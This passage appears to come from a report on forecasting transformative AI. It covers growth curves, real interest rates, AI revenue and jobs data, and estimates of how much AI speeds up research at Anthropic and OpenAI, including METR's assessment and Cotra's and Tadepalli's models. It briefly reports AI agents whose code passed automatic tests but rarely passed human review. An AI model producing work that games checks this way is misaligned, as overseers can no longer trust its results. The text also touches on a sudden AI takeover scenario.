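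Roodman took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of an explosion. As a warning against reading such curves literally, he recalled that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and the projected date has now passed.

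Output may be departing from its curve in the same way. Roodman's model overestimated growth at all four of its data points since 1990. The curve implies growth of over 6% a year in 2019 and about 9% by the end of 2026, but output grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. A forecaster who takes the 2047 date seriously has to explain why growth stopped accelerating and what would make it accelerate again.

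AI is the usual answer to what could make growth accelerate again. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people had more ideas, but richer societies now have fewer children. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which summarises a 2021 report by Davidson, notes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour, because more capital then produces more output, which can be invested in more capital. This makes very fast growth after transformative AI more plausible, but it doesn't indicate when such AI will arrive, so the date has to be estimated from other evidence.

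### What lenders would charge

In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that investors who expected transformative AI would demand much higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates before it arrived.

The argument compares spending a dollar now with lending it for a year. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth 1/c^θ to a person who consumes c. The dollar is then worth less to a richer person, and θ measures how quickly its value falls. People also discount the future at a small rate ρ, out of impatience. If consumption grows at a rate g, lending at a real rate r is worth exactly as much as spending when

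1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

For small rates, this is approximately

r = ρ + θg

At any lower rate, people who expect to be richer would rather borrow than lend, and their borrowing pushes the rate up. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. Market rates in the post's data had never gone above 5%.

Expected extinction also raises r, because a loan is worthless to a lender who will not be alive to collect it. A small yearly chance p of extinction works like extra impatience and adds about p to the rate. In the post's example, humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, so a lender needs 100% interest to break even on average. An expected disaster that people would survive is thought to lower r, because people save more to get through it.

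Nobody has measured how extinction risk affects interest rates, so the evidence comes from the behavior of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy.

Chow and colleagues then calculated what 30-year real rates should be under different AI timelines. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise bring growth of 30% a year.

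| Chance of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | +3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | +13.0 |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that market rates implied a very low probability of transformative AI within ten years and not an especially high one within 30 to 50. If markets were wrong, anyone who expected transformative AI soon could profit by betting that rates would rise.

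The last two rows assume that in each year AI has not yet arrived, it is equally likely to arrive in the next. This assumption matters a great deal because a 30-year bond is worth most in futures where AI never arrives and money is still scarce, so those futures largely set its price. Suppose investors thought growth was equally likely to jump to 30% at once or to stay at 2% for good. The same rule would put the 30-year rate at about 5.4%, only 2.4 points above its level with no chance of AI. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence against the claim that investors are nearly certain of AI within a few decades, but weaker evidence against the claim that they see an even chance of AI very soon.

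### Real rates since 2022

Long-term real rates have risen a good deal since the post. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) put the US 30-year real rate at around 3% in August 2026, close to its highest in 18 years. The 10-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

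If AI expectations explained the whole 1.4-point rise in the 30-year rate, the rise would correspond in the table to slightly more than a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They probably explain much less. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, and considered inflation and government deficits the main causes. A fifth of 1.4 points is about 0.3 points, which is less than the model's effect for a 10% chance by 2043.

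Other analysts explain the rise in yields differently. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026), Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank says yields may reflect an expected productivity boom. Brooks (2026) argues in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* that data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the US budget deficit as the cause.

AI can also raise interest rates because its builders borrow so much. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. This borrowing shows that a few companies expect AI to be profitable, but not that their lenders expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

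### Are the markets informed?

The argument assumes that investors have thought about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues reply that investors have good reason to, since a three-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates would change the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion. Market prices have also revealed surprising information before. After the first hydrogen bomb tests, the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from the soaring share prices of lithium producers that lithium was the material used.

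Shareholders in lithium producers could collect their winnings, but a trader who bets on rising rates is paid only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. If AI killed everyone overnight, the bet would never pay off. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but consider it narrow, since it requires a very sudden takeover that investors don't foresee. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, the LessWrong version of the post, argued over whether traders had analysed the question at all. One suggested that if traders hadn't, that could itself be a sign that there was no money in it.

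A more basic objection is that expected growth might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings valuable new goods that nobody can buy today, people may want to save for them, even if they expect to be richer. Rates also depend on who gets the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues had expected inequality to weaken the effect of growth on rates but not to reverse it, because the investors who become rich also hold most of the wealth that sets interest rates.

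The historical evidence on the relationship between growth and real interest rates is also mixed. A paper that grew out of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the 2023 academic version of the argument, finds higher medium-term real rates in countries with faster growth. Studies using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation have found a modest or negative relationship.

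Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bonds responded to 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, US government bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around a release and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

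The simple rule predicts the opposite if good AI news means faster growth. Under a standard model, the average release either lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 points. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, questions whether investors became more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe the alternative explanation as a change in the safety of government debt, with investors accepting a lower yield if AI improves public finances. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fall after releases of closed ones.

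Bond investors seem to react to AI, but economists disagree about whether the reaction should raise or lower yields. If investors' growing confidence in AI can lower yields, low yields are no longer clear evidence of long timelines. Investors have been right so far to reject the very shortest timelines, since 2027 is less than a month away and transformative AI has not arrived. That is only weak evidence that they are right about the 2030s.

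### Extending revenue

AI that did most of the world's work would earn a large share of the world's income. The simplest revenue forecast therefore extrapolates AI sales until they are comparable with world output, about $74 trillion in 2019. The next table shows this calculation for a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Years to $500 billion | Years to $5 trillion | Years to $50 trillion |
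|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Twofold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, and a figure such as $5 trillion is meaningful outside the AI industry. But young companies nearly always grow more slowly as they get bigger, and none has grown to the size of the world economy. Forecasters also have to decide which companies' revenue to extrapolate. Nvidia's sales of AI chips, for example, are mostly other companies' spending on AI, and they can rise for years before those companies earn anything from it.

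The AI Futures Project ties revenue to ability instead of time. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* fitted the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

With the index rising by about 15 points a year, this matches the tenfold yearly growth that Anthropic had kept up for several years. Using the index lets a forecast reflect changes in the pace of AI. If data centre construction slows, or AI starts to speed up research, the index's growth rate changes and so does the revenue forecast. The fit leaves out other influences on sales, such as the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and its margin. To allow for these, the forecasters assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year.

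They then had to guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder. No past case helps with this. At their assumed growth rates, a tenfold error in the guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months, which is tolerable for a forecast of the 2030s but large for one of 2028. Revenue could be lower than they guessed if competition drives down prices, or if the company keeps its best system for its own researchers, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. It could be higher if customers pay enormous sums for AI that still needs human engineers. Partly because of this uncertainty, the project gives revenue less weight than coding uplift.

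### Aschenbrenner's forecasts of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast how AI revenue and investment would grow in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought it plausible that AI would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Before then, he expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and investment to approach a trillion dollars.

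Revenue fell short of the predicted $100 billion a year. The most generous count in March 2026 was about $60 billion, and reports that spring put OpenAI at a little over $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion. How far behind the prediction this is depends on which revenue counts. If revenue was growing three- to fivefold a year, the $60 billion would have reached $100 billion between July and September 2026, a few months late at most. OpenAI alone would have needed until 2027.

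Missing by less than a factor of two is a good result for a two-year forecast of something growing this fast. This kind of miss is also unusual, since most respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated the leading companies' revenue by almost half when forecasting only a year ahead.

Investment ran ahead of his projections. Companies invest according to what they expect AI to earn, so investment reveals their beliefs earlier than revenue does. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which the capital spending of large American technology companies implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty. Long-term interest rates still did not suggest high expected growth in March 2026, when Halperin discussed the contrast in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). AI companies and government bond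 investors evidently expected different futures, or at least had different reasons to act on their expectations.

Aschenbrenner's record supports his argument that spending and computing power devoted to AI would increase greatly. His date for AGI also depends on how much that spending improves AI's abilities, which good forecasts of spending don't establish.

### Jobs and output

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so AI was not yet replacing workers across the economy. However, HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) describes stalled hiring and a small fall in employment that month.

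Counts of layoffs are also low. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bank estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied. Both figures are rough. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and layoff counts omit people who were never hired. According to Goldman, AI was holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, where a wider effect would probably show first.

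Software offers the best early evidence of AI's effect on productivity, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

AI can increase the amount of code programmers write without increasing software releases or use to the same extent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that downloads did not rise to match. Someone who measured only code would therefore think AI had nearly tripled programmers' output, even though people's use of software had hardly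 changed.

Other steps in making software could account for the gap. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The whole release would then be about 1.3 times as fast, which would match the study. Even if writing code took no time, releases would be only about 1.6 times as fast until AI also helped to choose features, check the results and find users. The 36% is invented, but the same kind of limit applies to any job that AI automates in part.

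The same limit makes economy-wide data a late indicator. Ashok Bhatia of the investment firm Neuberger put US growth at 1.5% to 2% in August 2026, in the Reuters article on bond yields. That is far below the 30% in the interest rate argument, but one would expect such growth shortly before transformative AI as well as decades before it. If AI can do 90% of every job, most people may keep their jobs and become more productive. Unemployment could then stay low until AI could do the remaining 10%. It could also rise because of an ordinary recession.

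### Early warning and the fall in AI shares

Of the four indicators, revenue is the most useful for advance warning. It rises as customers find AI more valuable, and new figures are available every few months. If a developer's revenue kept growing fivefold a year beyond a few hundred billion dollars, that would be unprecedented for any company. Output and employment mostly change after AI has spread, so they are better for confirming a transformation than for predicting one.

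Interest rates should in theory give the longest warning, since the yield on a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years. In practice, other causes move rates enough to hide the effect of small changes in beliefs about transformative AI. The US 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. That is nearly twice the rise their model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The effect would be unmistakable only if investors became largely convinced that transformative AI was coming, and by then the evidence that convinced them would probably already be public.

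Share prices also reflect expectations about the future, and those of AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

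A share is worth the company's future profits, discounted at some rate of interest, so its price can fall either because expected profits fall or because the interest rate rises. A company whose profits grow by 2% a year forever is worth about 33 times next year's profit if investors discount at 5%, but 25 times if they discount at 6%. The extra percentage point removes a quarter of the company's value even though its expected profits haven't changed. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to AI timelines because AI that brought rapid growth would raise both profits and interest rates, so share prices could rise or fall. A forecaster also can't tell from share prices alone whether investors fear extinction or poor profits.

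Higher interest rates do not explain this particular fall. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) shows the nominal US 30-year yield falling from 5.66% on 5 October to 5.30% on 23 November. On 15 October yields dropped even though inflation had come in higher than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, linked that drop to worries about AI and growth. Investors had apparently become less confident about profits, or wanted a larger reward for risk. A Reuters report on the 5 November fall, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), lists concerns about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

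The fall is weak evidence about when transformative AI will be possible, because none of those concerns is about what AI can do. AI can improve quickly while competition keeps profits low or companies overpay for data centres. METR published its faster time-horizon trend on 20 November, in the middle of the fall.

High real interest rates could still delay transformative AI. In August, Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights warned that technology companies were using up their cash and would need to borrow more, and that high real rates would then begin to hurt them. If investors also pay less for their shares, companies will find it harder to fund the next generation of data centres. Forecasts that assume ever larger training runs would then be too early, even if they were right about how much computation transformative AI needs.

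## How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters have turned to the companies that build AI for earlier warning than the whole economy can give. If AI speeds up AI research, an effect called uplift, better models arrive sooner and may speed up research again. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Unlike revenue, which rises because AI has improved, uplift would itself make AI improve faster.

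Uplift also has no ceiling, unlike a test score. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests of AI's research ability were saturating.

### Coding, labour and progress

The word "uplift" can refer to three quantities that differ widely. Coding uplift is how much faster people produce software. Labour uplift covers everything a researcher does, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's post on Claude Mythos Preview, read Anthropic's fourfold figure as labour uplift. The third quantity is how much faster AI models improve than they would without AI's help.

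A large coding uplift can shrink to a small change in the pace of progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in its baseline years. The company considered this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa worked out what it might imply for research in a July 2026 note for METR (2026). Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does nothing for the other half. A standard economic formula then gives

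research labour = √(code × everything else)

Eight times as much code therefore amounts to √8, or about 2.8 times as much labour. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so Kwa used a rule of Greenblatt's:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computation for experiments^0.45

If computation for experiments stays the same, 2.8 times the labour makes algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast. Making it twice as fast would take 3.5 times the labour. Models also improve because companies train them with more computation, which the extra labour doesn't affect. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, 2.8 times the labour would make models improve only about 1.4 times as fast.

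Even the first step may give too high a figure, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job. Kwa roughly estimates that this padding inflates the line count by a factor of 1.83, and correcting for it reduces the labour uplift from 2.8x to 2.1x. Researchers also have AI write code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

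### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2025), but the developers believed AI had made them faster, by about 20% according to Kwa. METR also had an AI agent attempt some of the tasks alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

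METR presented this result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it as a comparison group. This problem already affected METR's February 2026 update, which found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) notes that such trials are also becoming more expensive, because people give up more by working without AI.

METR therefore tried a cheaper method on seven of its technical staff. It used an AI model to estimate, from 5,305 records of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the staff completed the tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as such an engineer would have. But the records cover only work that they chose to do with Claude, so, as with software releases, the gain across the whole job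 was probably much smaller.

### Agents at OpenAI

By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this doesn't mean research is three times as fast, because the figure measures how long the agents run, not whether experiments succeed or models improve.

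That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

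OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from 18 November, is more useful to a forecaster because it measures how often agents succeed. When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

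A 46% success rate saves less than 46% of the work, because every delegated task takes some time to explain and check. Suppose researchers delegate 100 three-hour tasks, spend half an hour (an invented figure) explaining and checking each one, and then do the 54 failed tasks themselves. This takes 212 hours instead of 300, so they get through this work about 1.4 times as fast. The comparison with March is also uncertain, because researchers choose what to delegate. If they now give agents harder tasks, the doubled success rate understates the agents' improvement.

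OpenAI's spending suggests it finds AI's help valuable. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, but it could have used the same computing power to serve customers.

### How far to trust the staff

Anthropic has surveyed its employees about how much AI speeds up their work. According to a post that wunan quoted on LessWrong, one of the company's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) gave a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. The survey for Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave about 4x. By October, staff estimated an average speedup of about 12x from the most capable internal model.

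These answers don't form a time series, because the October figure came from informal emoji polls on the company's Slack rather than from another survey. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The employees were also describing their own work, which people judge badly. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4, and nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff estimate theirs more or less accurately.

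Small surveys can mislead in the other direction too. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

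The reports are compatible with overall progress speeding up by less than the uplifts they describe. Under Greenblatt's rule, if algorithms account for half of progress, a 4x labour uplift would make models improve about 1.6 times as fast, and a 12x uplift about 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore report a 4x uplift from its staff in April while estimating its overall speedup at well below 2x.

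Anthropic's official statements also need checking. Its public report in August put the speedup below a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just below two, in which Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

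### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's best evidence came from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

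| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies can move the estimate anywhere in the second row's range, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

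METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In its analysis of Mythos Preview, Forecasting AI Futures had raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes more heavily to its own internal tests.

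Part of the apparent acceleration may also be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see just a jump. The scores of unreleased models are the main public evidence that growth stayed faster after the jump.

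METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the AI Futures Project used in November.

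Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

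METR's independence counts in favour of its judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The team was not unanimous about the doubled pace.

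Anthropic had a practical reason to care whether the figure was above two, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, AI must be improving, or the company must expect it to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research, not faster growth in computation or other inputs. In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

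METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold too. That is a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgement, but the published figures are not conclusive. The index's central estimate is 1.9, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy calls for comparison with the fastest period.

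### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used three steps to estimate how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

She began with training computation. It was not growing unusually fast, so better algorithms had to supply all of the extra progress:

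speedup of algorithmic progress = 1 + (overall speedup − 1) ÷ algorithms' earlier share of progress

If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they supplied two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the overall speedup and AI's part in it.

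She then accounted for experiments by assuming that labour and computation for experiments matter equally. Each therefore has an exponent of one half, close to Greenblatt's 0.55 and 0.45. If computation for experiments grows no faster than before, the labour uplift must be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, so a speedup of 2x to 3x requires a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

The last step accounts for diminishing returns, since researchers find the easiest improvements first and each further one takes more work. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growth in computation made up for this. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while their number still grows at about the old rate. AI's contribution must therefore keep rising just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimated that after several months the uplift might need to be about 10x, though she called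 the figure very uncertain.

A tenfold labour uplift would be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff. Ten people get less than ten times as much done in an hour as one person, because they have to coordinate and wait for one another. Cotra compares the uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies her first two steps, assuming that algorithms used to supply half of progress.

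| AI's effect on overall progress | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6x |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2x |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8x |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9x |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25x |

The overall speedups that would not have surprised METR therefore imply labour uplifts from under 3x to 25x. Cotra noted that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x in the Slack polls. Neither number is firm, which makes the match less persuasive.

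### More computers for experiments

Cotra's second step assumes that Anthropic did not increase its computation for experiments unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic probably did increase it unusually fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but that is separate from the computation used for experiments.

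Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also raises computation for experiments K-fold. Greenblatt's rule then gives

pace of algorithmic progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take a labour uplift of only 3x, compared with 7.4x if computation for experiments stayed the same. Tadepalli's argument therefore affects Cotra's tenfold uplift as well as METR's 80%.

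In this model, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and computation for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes how Tadepalli applied this split to METR's 80%. The result attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI, 36% to research computation, and the remaining 20% to other causes. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's direct contribution makes it about 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.7.

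Tadepalli anticipated several objections, including that the calculation assumes extra computation always costs the same, when a company has to buy more chips or take computing power away from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less computation and more of the credit should go to AI. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of the amount used.

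Anthropic might also have been slow to move its computing power. But AI would deserve 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe. METR's figure would also hold if labour mattered far more than computation, with exponents of about 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for computation. He doubts that too, because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on computation for research.

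His case is plausible, but he infers what Anthropic did from what a well-run company would do, rather than measuring it. The interviews give his case some support. One researcher told METR that ideas and computation, rather than code, now limited the work. Another said people could try ten ideas and see which worked. A shortage of computation would explain why Anthropic wanted more of it, but not how much it added.

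The dispute is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra computation because AI had given it more ideas to test, without AI it might not have bought that computation, and most of the acceleration might not have happened. In that sense, 80% or more of the acceleration could be due to AI even if Tadepalli's model is correct.

The split still matters for forecasting because a company can move computing power into research only until it runs short for training and for customers. After that, it has to wait for new chips. AI's direct help has no such limit. If nearly half of the combined effect came from extra computation, the pace could level off even while AI kept improving. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli agrees that computation is not an obvious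 bottleneck and attributes this to Anthropic's ability to keep adding more.

### Dating transformative AI from one company's pace

A doubled pace can be used to adjust a forecast from another anchor, but it doesn't give a date on its own, because the date also depends on how much progress remains. If transformative AI would be ten years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, it would be 5.3 years away at a steady 1.9 times that pace and 7.1 years away at 1.4 times. METR's widest range for the index, 1.1 to 2.9 times, gives a wait of between 3.4 and 9.1 years.

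This adjustment is a mistake if the other forecast already uses recent data. METR's time horizon has been doubling faster since 2024, perhaps partly because AI is helping to build AI. A forecaster who extends the recent trend and then divides the wait by 1.9 counts the same speedup twice.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers also suggests that Anthropic's pace differs from the industry's. Anthropic could matter more than an average developer if it builds the first system that can automate research, but the assessment can't establish that it will. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks, and AI's research judgement may be improving much more slowly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

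Forecasts of much shorter timelines depend on the acceleration compounding. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset diminishing returns, and one year of faster progress isn't enough evidence that this will continue.

Outside forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while Anthropic had put it at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Staff surveys are a poor guide to the size of the speedup, but people who dismissed Anthropic's claims for that reason went too far, because the company was right that a substantial speedup had begun.

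More measurements would make the indicator much easier to use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data. If the figures on computing power separate experiments from training, forecasters could use them to test Tadepalli's argument directly. During METR's assessment, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Forecasters would also need the same measurements from other companies, repeated often enough to show whether uplift is doubling at a steady rate.

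## The AI Futures Project's changing choice of anchor

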